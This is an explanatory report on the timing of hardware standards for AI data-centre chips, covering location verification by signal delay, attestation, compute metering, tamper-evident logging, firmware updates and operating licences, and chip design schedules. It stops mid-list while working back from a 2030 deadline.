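# When to fix technical standards for AI chips

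## Why the date of a hardware standard matters

A hardware standard for AI chips sets out what the chips must be able to do or how they must do it. An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to train or run AI models, such as a high-end graphics processing unit (GPU). Standards under discussion might require a chip to confirm which country it is in, keep a record of its use that nobody can alter undetected, or refuse any low-level software that its manufacturer has not signed. Much of the interest comes from US export controls, which restrict sales of the most capable chips to China and which smugglers have evaded. Researchers have also proposed using such standards to report large training runs and to check compliance with a future treaty. Timing matters for all of these uses because engineers can add some functions to a chip only while they are designing it, and the chip then stays in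 service for years.

NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, ran into this problem with software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, in December 2025 the company planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation (a chip's signed statement about its own identity and state) than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. NVIDIA was still looking at options for the older chips.

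In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported AI chips are. Ampere and Hopper chips have only the security circuits that NVIDIA's engineers chose years earlier. Blackwell chips are better equipped for location checks. Chips about to enter manufacture may be too close to a finished design to add a circuit without delaying the product. The same statutory date would therefore affect each generation differently, and a single operator may own several generations.

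Lawmakers can spare chip designers late changes by requiring only what existing chips can do. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a chip-security amendment that a Michigan congressman offered to the House defence bill, takes this approach. It would limit the initial requirement to techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, and it does not direct the Commerce Department to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. But the strength of the check would then depend on the security circuits that chip companies had already decided to include, mostly for commercial reasons.

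### What the requirements ask of a chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A standard can therefore cover nearly all large-scale AI training without affecting the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

Most proposals centre on on-chip governance features, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that let an outside party verify or limit where or how someone uses the chip. Location verification is the best-known example. O'Gara and colleagues also describe verifiable reports on the size of a training run, and limits on how many chips an operator can wire together into one fast cluster. An operating licence is stricter. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American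 Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares it to the licence key for commercial software. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the key periodically, and the chip stops working without a current one.

Logging requirements concern the record of what a chip has done. Chips often already collect the data for such a record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, notes that NVIDIA's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power consumption. But NVIDIA's engineers meant those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a log built on them is about as trustworthy as the firmware that reads them. This is why people have proposed tamper-evident logs, in which any alteration leaves a trace.

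Secure update hardware controls which firmware a chip can run. The simplest version rejects any firmware the manufacturer has not signed. CNAS proposed a stronger version, a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip that would also stop the chip from operating on out-of-date firmware, so that owners could not avoid installing security fixes. This may be the most important requirement for timing, because it determines how much of everything else the manufacturer can repair after sale.

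### Firmware, fuses and the root of trust

Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip, and the manufacturer can usually update it after sale. The chip has to check the firmware before running it. Designers give this job to a root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds the chip's keys and examines the firmware at start-up. Ordinary firmware can't do the check, because an attacker who could replace the firmware would also replace the checker. The root of trust's first instructions typically sit in read-only memory, whose contents the factory fixes in the pattern of the silicon.

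The manufacturer uses fuses to store values that must differ between chips or be impossible to reverse. Each fuse is a single bit that the manufacturer can burn into the finished chip once and never change back. A group of fuses might hold the chip's secret identity, a fingerprint of the manufacturer's signing key, or the lowest firmware version the chip will accept.

In outline, the root of trust then starts the chip by reading the signing key that came with the firmware and comparing its fingerprint with the one in the fuses. It uses the key to check the firmware's signature, then compares the version number with the minimum in the fuses. If all three checks pass, it lets the firmware run. When someone finds a serious flaw in the firmware, the manufacturer can issue a corrected version and burn another fuse so that the chip will never run the flawed one again. But an ordinary update cannot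 fix a flaw in the read-only instructions, so every chip of that design has the same fault until it leaves service.

Attestation uses the same circuit to show a remote verifier which chip is replying and what firmware it is running. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The root of trust signs that number and a summary of the current firmware with a key that only this chip holds. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the random number ensures that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one. If the verifier also times the reply, it can put an upper limit on the chip's distance, because no signal travels faster than light. The signature shows that the reply did not come from another computer closer by. If a thief can extract the key, however, another computer can sign the reply, and the timing no longer shows where the chip is. Someone who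 buys a smuggled chip has physical access to it, and CNAS warned that companies do not typically design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with such access.

### From architecture to retirement

A chip begins as an architecture, a plan of which blocks it will contain and how they connect. Engineers turn the plan into detailed logic, test the logic in simulation, and lay it out as physical shapes. The company then sends the finished design for manufacture, a step called tape-out. The factory makes the silicon, and other plants package and test it. At some point during these steps, the manufacturer loads keys and burns fuses. Server makers mount the chips, operators install them, and the vendor supplies firmware updates for as long as it supports the product. The first owner may resell the chips before someone retires them.

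The later a rule-maker acts in a chip's life, the fewer changes it can obtain. During architecture, designers can weigh a new security block against other uses of the space. During layout, adding the block means redoing finished work, and after tape-out it means a revised design and another manufacturing run. Once the chips are in service, only the firmware, any unburned fuses and equipment outside the chip can change, and the firmware can change only until the vendor stops issuing updates.

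### Four things that lock in

Lock-in occurs when changing a design is so difficult or expensive that an inferior one stays in use. With AI chips, lock-in can affect more than the silicon. Nobody can edit the silicon after manufacture, but it is in one respect the easiest part to correct, because designers can change it in each new generation.

Software written for a chip may outlast several generations of that chip. Drivers, cluster-management tools and verification servers are all written to read the chip's responses in a certain format, and a vendor that improves the circuit may keep the old format to avoid breaking its customers' systems.

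The installed base, meaning the chips already in use, also makes a standard harder to replace. According to NVIDIA, Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets its customers verify the identity and location of their chips, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by November 2026. Anyone who wants a better protocol has to either persuade the owners of those GPUs to switch or run both protocols side by side.

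Contracts and certificates also become hard to change, which engineers tend to forget. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that Fleet Intelligence records feed audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. CNAS recommended that the department grant export licences according to a device's security features. That is a sensible incentive, but each licence then depends on a particular set of features, and anyone revising those features also has to deal with the licences, which a firmware patch can't update.

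### Late and early

A requirement is late for a given chip if it arrives after the last point at which designers could have included the required feature. The harm this can cause depends largely on how the rule treats existing chips. If the rule exempts them (known as grandfathering), chips without the feature stay in use and nobody can verify them. If it does not, they become stranded hardware, meaning working machines that lose value or permitted uses because they cannot meet a standard that did not exist when their owners bought them. A regulator can divide the damage, for example by exempting chips only in some countries, but cannot eliminate it.

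How much is at stake depends on how long the feature takes to arrive. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites a further four years before chips with metering features would be widespread enough. For most of that time, the majority of chips in use would lack the feature.

A requirement comes too early if it commits manufacturers to a design before anyone knows enough to choose well. Every manufacturer then builds the same poor choice into every chip, and an attacker who defeats one chip has a method for defeating them all.

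On-chip compute metering, which counts the calculations a chip performs, shows how open the choice can be. Ansari describes three competing architectures:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each able to shut off essential logic. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The redundancy is attractive, but the blocks lie exposed across the surface with no single tamper-proof boundary round them.
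- One auxiliary "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, through which all the chip's traffic passes. It is easier to protect physically. It is also a single point of failure, and the published literature does not address how much it would slow the chip.
- The existing performance counters with licence limits added, which is the cheapest route and, in Ansari's judgment, the weakest against a determined adversary.

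Ansari favours a mixture, with counters for cooperative domestic providers in the near term and enclosed processors where the stakes are higher. That is a reasonable guess, but no working prototype exists to test it against, so legislators who prescribed one of the three in December 2026 would risk choosing the wrong one.

Such a law would also be late, since no chip now in service has the enclosed processor or the distributed blocks. A rule can come too late for existing hardware and still be written before enough is known. Other rules may avoid both problems. O'Gara and colleagues note that some governance features need no new circuits and could be added by changing firmware or drivers, provided that the chip already has the security functions they rely on.

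### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

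AI chips fit this description with some complications. Control over a chip drops sharply at tape-out instead of fading gradually, and the next generation restores part of it. Control also depends on how concentrated the industry is. A common requirement is practical now because a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries design and make nearly all the leading chips. Ansari argues that this window is narrowing and that the research needed for the most demanding features could take about as long as it stays open. If so, a government that waits for full knowledge may no longer be able to regulate the companies that make the leading chips.

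Nobody yet knows how the enclosed processor would hold up against a hostile state, and only experience can show it. But companies already have some of the information that legislators lack. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, had said in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. This is only one legislator's recollection, but it suggests that a rule-maker can shorten the wait for some of this information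 by asking better questions or paying for an independent test.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Advocates of on-chip governance similarly propose building the capability in early and deciding later whether to use it. CNAS observed that mandated features need not be used as soon as they are in chips, and O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to create tools that governments and developers can choose whether to adopt. But buyers abroad may see little difference between an unused control and an active one. The Standard reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors after American calls for location verification, although NVIDIA denies that its chips have any.

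### Who can set a standard

A legislature can bind every company that sells from its territory and can attach penalties, but it is slow and rarely knows when a chip company will finalise a design. The committee vote on the Chip Security Act took place on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), ten months after the bill was introduced. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee did not signal support for a slate of chip-export bills until 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

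Legislatures therefore tend to leave the technical choice to an agency. Huizenga's text would have the Secretary of Commerce select the mechanisms, vary them by region or by company, and reassess them later. An agency can revise its own rule without a new statute and hire people who understand root-of-trust circuits, but it still depends heavily on what the industry tells it.

Standards bodies write specifications but usually cannot compel anyone to follow them. People follow them because a law requires it, a large buyer demands it, or it is convenient. CNAS wanted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government standards agency, to lead the effort on AI chips and to publish standards together with reference implementations that companies could copy.

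In an industry consortium, the companies write the specification themselves. This is how the Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most modern PCs, was developed, as was Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started together. Members know their own tape-out dates and can agree on a feature in time to meet them, but they can also leave out anything that none of them wants to build.

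A dominant vendor can impose a standard without anyone else's agreement. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It could do so because the tool was already running on chips in the field. The requirement applies only to NVIDIA's customers, and NVIDIA can withdraw it, but it may still shape the law. If Congress limits a requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, a tool that already covers 100,000 chips is the obvious candidate, and NVIDIA will have settled much of the standard before the agency begins to draft it.

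## Sorting requirements into silicon and software

Whether a requirement is early or late depends on what it would change. A vendor can update the firmware, or the host server's software, on hardware already in service. A server maker can introduce a different circuit board or a protective casing without waiting for a new chip. A change to the silicon has to wait for a chip generation that engineers have not finished designing. The first step is therefore to work out which of these changes a requirement needs.

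A requirement is easier to sort once its parts have been sorted. To report its location, a chip needs a secret key that identifies it, some protection for that key, a connection to the verifier's servers, and software that answers timed messages. Engineers can write the software at any time, but they can't add a protected key to a finished chip. The whole requirement belongs in the same category as its most demanding part, so location reporting belongs with silicon, because the software can't do the job without the key.

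Whether a requirement belongs to silicon or software can also depend on the chip generation. Ansari describes NVIDIA's H100, the main Hopper chip, as having keys fused into it at manufacture, a start-up check that its firmware is signed, and attestation. A rule that relies on these features is a software rule for the H100 but a silicon rule for any chip that lacks them.

### Twenty mechanisms and one forecast

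Ansari divides the 20 mechanisms by purpose (seven for monitoring, six for verification, seven for enforcement) and rates each one's readiness on a four-grade scale. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" means only engineering remains. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has set out a clear way to build a "speculative" one. Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings come from published work, so they can't reflect anything chip companies have kept private.

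About half of the mechanisms need nothing from the chip. These include cloud providers' billing records, customer identity checks, power meters, customs data and visits to data centres, most of which are deployable now. A government that only wants domestic cloud companies to report large training runs may not need a chip standard. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, across ten model architectures, from signals such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, including compute metering and hardware off-switches, are still at the R&D stage.

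The main source for development times is a CNAS forecast from January 2024. CNAS thought that chips at the time already had some of the necessary parts and that moderate effort would close most of the gaps. Its estimate of 18 months to four years was for the hard part, physical security. If leading firms had started immediately, the estimate would have put completion between July 2025 and January 2028. But CNAS was estimating how long the work would take if firms did it, so the lack of a finished design in 2026 neither refutes nor supports the forecast.

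The table below sorts six common proposals. The development times are forecasts except where a product exists.

| Mechanism | Firmware or server software | Board or enclosure | New silicon | Maturity | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Timed, signed replies from chips with a protected key | Casing that protects the key | Key storage hardened against physical attack | Near-term in software; requires R&D with strong tamper resistance (Ansari) | Software version in service; no separate forecast for hardened version |
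| Compute metering | Reports from existing counters | Separate guarantee processor | Security blocks across the chip, or counters that firmware cannot alter | Requires R&D (Ansari) | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread (Ansari) |
| Tamper-evident logging | Linked, signed log entries | Protected storage | Trustworthy counters to feed the log | Requires R&D for logs of training runs (Ansari) | No specific forecast |
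| Signed updates with rollback protection | New minimum version, if unburned fuses remain | Little to gain | Start-up check, fuses, module that forces updates | Signed start-up in service on the H100; forced updates not yet | 18 months to 4 years for a hardened module (CNAS) |
| Renewable operating licences | Early version tied to an export licence | Licence check in a guarantee processor | Dedicated security module or off-switch blocks | Near-term on commercial security features; requires R&D for hostile settings (Ansari) | Short term in firmware; 18 months to 4 years hardened (CNAS) |
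| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof enclosure | Nothing | Seals, sensors, casing | Circuits that erase secrets | Basic tamper evidence available; strong protection requires R&D | 18 months to 4 years (CNAS) |

How ready a mechanism is doesn't depend on where it falls in the table. Logs of training runs could mostly be done in software, but they aren't ready because researchers haven't finished the protocols. Adding fuses is routine engineering, but it has to wait for the next chip.

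### Location from signal delay

In location verification by signal delay, a trusted server times the chip's signed reply to a random number. If the round trip takes a time *T*, the signal has covered the distance twice, and it cannot have travelled faster than light:

distance ≤ *c* × *T* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km. Light in optical fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of that speed, which makes 100 km per millisecond more realistic. A cautious verifier uses the 150 km figure because no signal can exceed it.

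Suppose a server in Singapore messages a chip and receives a reply after 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 km, which rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away, and the mainland, which is farther still. A reply after 15 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 2,250 km, so the chip could be in Hainan or near the server on a congested network. To reduce the effect of congestion, the verifier can send several messages and keep the fastest reply. It can also use servers in several cities. Each server's result gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

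The required reply time depends on geography. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond. The chip's processing time matters at that scale, because each millisecond it takes to produce the signature adds 150 km to the radius of the circle in which it could be located. Firmware that is fast enough in Singapore might be too slow in Hanoi, and a faster reply might need a dedicated circuit.

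*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared this approach with satellite positioning. GPS is much more precise, but its readings are easier to falsify, and export enforcement rarely needs precision to the metre. The paper's main finding was that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap. Ansari relays its figures of several dozen servers and less than $1 million to set up and run the system for several years. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add such software so that owners could prove a chip was outside China.

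### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough comparison of tracking methods so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote it with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, explained the work to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They reviewed physical, postal and video inspections; inventory software; and geolocation by GPS, network layout or signal delay. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

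The team then compared the cost of the two remaining methods, physical inspections and signal delay. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, so the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should detect. Signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

The ranking of the two methods held in every run, so it doesn't depend on guessing the true amount of smuggling, provided that amount lies within the simulated range. But the result doesn't show whether either method is worth its cost. That depends partly on how many smugglers it would deter, which Feldgoise called unknowable. Someone also has to check in person when a chip appears to be in the wrong place, so CSET treats inspections as a supplement to signal delay. CSET recommends that the Bureau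 of Industry and Security initially accept any method that meets the four criteria.

Firmware updates cannot remove the limits of using signal delay to locate chips. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. By the formula above, that distance corresponds to a round trip of about a fifth of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to tell most countries apart, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Signal delay also cannot show who is renting the chip over the internet, so a rule against remote use by Chinese companies needs another mechanism.

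### What companies have built since 2024

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the largest working example. A small program on the customer's server collects readings from the chips and sends them to NVIDIA. NVIDIA explains that, for attestation, a remote service compares the chip's signed measurements with reference values from the firmware's original build and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the system combines the readings with communication delays to estimate where the equipment is.

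All of this is software. NVIDIA announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional program that could read data but not change a chip's settings, and it denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware or kill switches. The company was therefore able to make the program a condition for overseas neoclouds within a year, without a new chip.

Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips get the monitoring without attestation, although Ansari describes attestation as an existing function of the H100, a Hopper chip. Hopper may lack hardware that this product needs, or NVIDIA may have chosen not to support attestation on Hopper in this product. A regulator should find out which before it rules out the whole generation, because only missing hardware would require new silicon.

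It is also unclear whether the tool would meet CSET's criteria. If trusted servers time a reply that the chip itself has signed, the tool is close to the signal-delay method that CSET accepted. If it relies mainly on what the customer's server reports, it is closer to the inventory software that CSET rejected as insecure. Requiring a signed and timed reply would rule out the second design, which a requirement to "use Fleet Intelligence" would allow.

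Different software might let the older chips do more. Ansari cites the IAPS paper's assessment that the H100's existing security functions could support signed location reports, although the industry still disputes whether the technology is ready for a mandate.

### Meters and guarantee processors

Compute metering is harder to place, because each of the three architectures in Ansari's survey needs something different. One uses existing counters, which software can report today. Another, designed by an engineer named Petrie, uses distributed security blocks that have to be in the silicon from the start. Each block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes and is topped up by a signed licence. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the piece of logic it guards.

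Petrie and colleagues proposed the guarantee processor as part of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. All of the AI chip's instructions and data pass through this processor, so it can count the computation in a training run without double-counting. It could also record fingerprints of the training data, check the conditions under which someone uses a model, or support a negative claim, such as that the chip did not take part in a certain run. If sensors in its casing detect a break-in, the processor erases its secrets and may blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

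On this description, a first version could go on the board next to an unmodified AI chip, so it would be available sooner than the distributed blocks. The proposal's designers were confident that some variant would work, but they expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. They thought high physical security could take several years.

Scale is another problem. A frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips, but according to Ansari, the H100's confidential computing, which isolates code and data even from the machine's owner, does not support work spread across several GPUs. The H100 can therefore attest to a small, contained task but not to a whole frontier run. NVIDIA has suggested that a later generation will remove this limit, so for workload reports, the chip's generation may matter more than any firmware.

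### Logs that show alteration

The basic method for a tamper-evident log is old and needs no special circuit. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. A verifier who already holds the latest hash will see that the log no longer matches. The chip can also sign the hash, which ties the log to that chip.

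Tamper-evident logging protects an entry only after it has been written. If the counter that supplied the figure was wrong, the log preserves the wrong figure. If a legislature requires tamper-evident logs without specifying how trustworthy the counters must be, it may get software that complies with the law but provides little useful information. Meeting a requirement for trustworthy counters may take new silicon.

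Logging AI training is more ambitious. Ansari describes a scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model during training, computes its hash, and stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors later take the logs from a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the snapshots match. Shavit suggests doing this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model, though more elegant, need too much computation at this scale. Writing the firmware looks manageable, but the protocol still needs work, and two rivals would have to be persuaded to agree on a cluster.

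### Updates and licences

Of the technologies discussed here, signed updates with rollback protection are the closest to finished. The H100 already starts only with signed firmware. But the manufacturer can block old versions after sale only while the chip has unburned fuses left. Rule-makers should therefore require enough spare fuses to last the chip's working life, since they are easy to include before manufacture but can't be added later.

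Forcing an owner to install an update is harder than making a chip reject a bad one. A chip that receives no messages can't detect that a newer version exists. The security module that CNAS proposed addresses this by allowing the chip to operate only with current firmware and, where a regulator wants it, a current licence. Ansari warns against implementing a cryptographic algorithm only in hardware, because the owner would have to replace the hardware if cryptographers abandoned the algorithm.

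CNAS suggested that chips exported to places where diversion is likely could receive an early form of operating licence through a firmware update, linked to the terms of the export licence. Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay, is a commercial precedent. Ansari compares it to a scheme described by RAND, a US research organisation, under which a GPU without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its performance. A stricter version needs a dedicated module and a way to measure when a licence runs out. Petrie's usage allowance does this without a trustworthy clock by counting computation instead of time.

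Better engineering will not settle who should have the power to renew. Ansari thinks many states would refuse a chip that one foreign government could switch off. Some designers propose requiring approval from several governments, but nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen if one government fails to answer.

### The adversary decides the column

Commercial chip security mostly protects an owner's data from other people, whereas export enforcement needs security that protects the verifier against the person who has the chip. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 passed the US government's test for cryptographic equipment at level 2. That level requires visible evidence of tampering, which is useful only if someone inspects the chip.

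CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and location verification could belong in a different column of the table for each. A cloud company that wants to stay on good terms with its supplier has little reason to interfere with the software, so a signed and timed reply may be enough. If the owner might cheat in secret, the chips also need a tamper-evident casing and occasional inspections. If a hostile state has the chips and refuses inspectors, the protection has to work without inspections, which suggests a need for new silicon and a tamper-proof enclosure.

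Metering's place in the table also depends on who receives the reports and who doesn't want them sent, which is why Ansari favours different architectures for cooperative providers and for treaties between rivals. A requirement that says only "chips must report their use" can't be placed until it specifies both.

Inspections can make a weaker mechanism sufficient. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1% of a large fleet and inspectors always recognise tampering on the chips they examine. If they examine 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that has been tampered with, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. This is why Ansari argues for tamper evidence on the model of nuclear inspections instead of unbreakable hardware. CNAS proposed reaching full protection in stages, starting with firmware, then adding tamper evidence, and then tamper-proofing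 later generations. The staged plan depends on inspectors having access to the chips, however, and an inspection agreement can lapse much faster than anyone can replace them.

Research can also move a requirement back towards software. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of by a key, which someone with physical access might extract. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. If that held across a whole fleet, chips without a well-protected key might qualify for location checks. But 100,000 GPUs are much harder to tell apart than a handful, so a regulator shouldn't yet count on fingerprinting to make older hardware eligible.

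## Finding the last date a requirement can enter a chip design

A requirement that needs new silicon has to reach the designers well before tape-out. A rule-maker can find the last useful date by counting back through the design stages from the month the chip should ship in volume. Chip companies seldom publish the dates of these stages, but those that emerged in 2026 for NVIDIA's Rubin and OpenAI's Jalapeño chips allow a rough estimate.

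### From the first plan to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip-design software from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides chip design into 13 stages, many of which overlap. Planners first set targets for speed, power, area and cost. Architects then draw the chip's main blocks, assign each an area, and decide how much data must pass between them. A new security block is easiest to add at this point, because it takes only engineers' time and unused space. The area budgets can grow later, so a small block may still be added after the architecture is complete. A guarantee processor that handles all of the chip's traffic is harder to add that late, because it changes how every other block connects.

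Engineers next write the register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what the logic does on each tick of the chip's clock. Only about 20–30% of this code is custom in most modern designs, according to Wong and colleagues. The rest comes from earlier chips or from suppliers who license ready-made blocks, including cryptographic ones. If a requirement changes a licensed block, the supplier has to finish the new version before the chip designer can use it.

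Verification, which checks that the code does what the designers intended, can take up to 70% of a project's total effort. Engineers run millions of simulated cases and, for critical blocks, prove properties mathematically, for example that ordinary software can't write to a protected register. A change at this stage means rewriting code and repeating tests. The last tenth of the test cases takes the longest, and engineers sometimes need weeks to write them.

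When the tests are complete, the company declares an RTL freeze. After that, it allows only bug fixes, each of which needs a formal change order, fresh verification and a check that the logic gates still match the code. For most governance features, this freeze is the deadline. During physical design, which comes next, software turns the code into gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them. Adding a block at this stage would mean moving finished blocks nearby and rechecking the timing of their signals. Engineers leave some spare cells, unused gates that they can connect later to repair a fault. After the final checks, the design goes to the factory.

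Published durations mostly cover this whole period, not its separate stages. A custom chip typically takes one and a half to two years to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor*. Jalapeño, which runs AI models but isn't meant for training them, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, according to OpenAI (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, counted about 16 months from when hiring for the team began in mid-2024. The 16-month figure is more useful to a rule-maker because a team can take in a new requirement most easily when it has engineers but no architecture.

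### What a change costs after tape-out

Fabrication takes three to four months. Jalapeño's designers finished in November 2025 and had been testing real chips for three months by late August 2026, so the first chips must have reached the laboratory about six months after the design was finished. Packaging the processor together with its memory probably accounts for some of the extra time. Engineers then look for faults, run reliability tests and fit the chips into boards and racks, and customers test the systems before they order in quantity.

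The first version of a chip, usually called A0, rarely goes into production. By a common convention, a revision that changes only the wiring is A1, and one that also changes the transistors is B0. The transistors sit at the bottom of the chip, and the wiring runs above them in metal layers, of which a high-performance AI processor can have up to 19. The factory prints each layer with its own masks, which work like stencils.

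For a wiring-only revision, the company reuses the transistor masks and buys new ones for the metal layers it has changed. If it kept half-finished wafers in reserve, it can also skip the early part of fabrication. Such a revision can correct a bad connection or bring spare cells into use, but it can't add a security block, because that would need new transistors.

A full mask set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and a new set adds months to the schedule. A wiring-only revision must cost some fraction of that, depending on how many layers change, but prices are harder to find. A redesign costs far more, since engineers have to repeat much of the verification and physical design. Wong and colleagues put a new design at hundreds of millions of dollars. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* gives $50 million to $75 million, including software, for start-ups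 using an older manufacturing process.

Delay is usually the largest cost. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so losing even 1% of one quarter's sales to a delay would cost it more than $1 billion. A government that paid for new masks would therefore cover only a small part of NVIDIA's loss.

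A second version of a chip can include modest improvements if engineers start on them early enough. Jalapeño's B0 was in the factory by August 2026, nine months after the first tape-out. Shan and colleagues report that it does about 25% more work per watt than A0 and has much better tracing, which records what the chip is doing internally. A regulator would want something similar from a usage log, but a request made in August would have been too late for B0 as well as A0.

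The time from tape-out to volume production varies widely. Rubin taped out in October 2025, and NVIDIA (2026) announced ten months later that the Vera Rubin platform was ramping into full production. That is probably close to the minimum, because the October date refers to the complete package, and engineers may have finished the dies inside it earlier. Most of Jalapeño's output is planned for the end of 2027, about two years after tape-out.

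### Yearly releases

NVIDIA releases a new platform about once a year. Its first Vera Rubin racks have shipped. Its published schedule has Vera Rubin Ultra following in 2027 and Feynman in 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). AMD has also committed to yearly releases, with the MI455X in 2026 and the MI500 series planned for 2027. Google announced its Trillium chip in May 2024 and Ironwood in April 2025, but generally says less in advance about later generations.

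A company can release a chip every year even if each one takes longer than a year to design, because the designs overlap. If each takes three years from architecture to volume production, the company has about three under way at once. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes such an overlap. The company's second chip was "deep in development" and its third was taking shape before it had deployed its first.

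A requirement that misses one freeze by a month is therefore delayed about a year, until the next chip. The delay may be two years if the next chip is mainly a larger version of the last one, as Rubin Ultra is of Rubin, because the company will want to reuse the blocks it has already verified.

Published release dates also change. In June, Shilov relayed a report that NVIDIA had cut Rubin Ultra from four pieces of silicon to two because of manufacturing concerns (*Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026). A week later, James attributed a delay in the rack to problems with a circuit board (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). NVIDIA insisted in July that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov noted that its chief executive had not addressed the rack (*Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*,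 2026). If the reports are right, the delay gives a regulator no extra time to add a requirement to the chip, because a late circuit board postpones the product without reopening the chip's design.

### Working back from January 2030

Suppose a government wants a feature in a chip that ships in volume in January 2030. The last date for a stable requirement is January 2030, minus the time from tape-out to volume, minus the time from the relevant design stage to tape-out. The table does this for three calendars:

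- The slow calendar allows 24 months for design and 24 from tape-out to volume, as with the bulk of Jalapeño's output.
- The middle one allows 18 months for design and 15 after tape-out.
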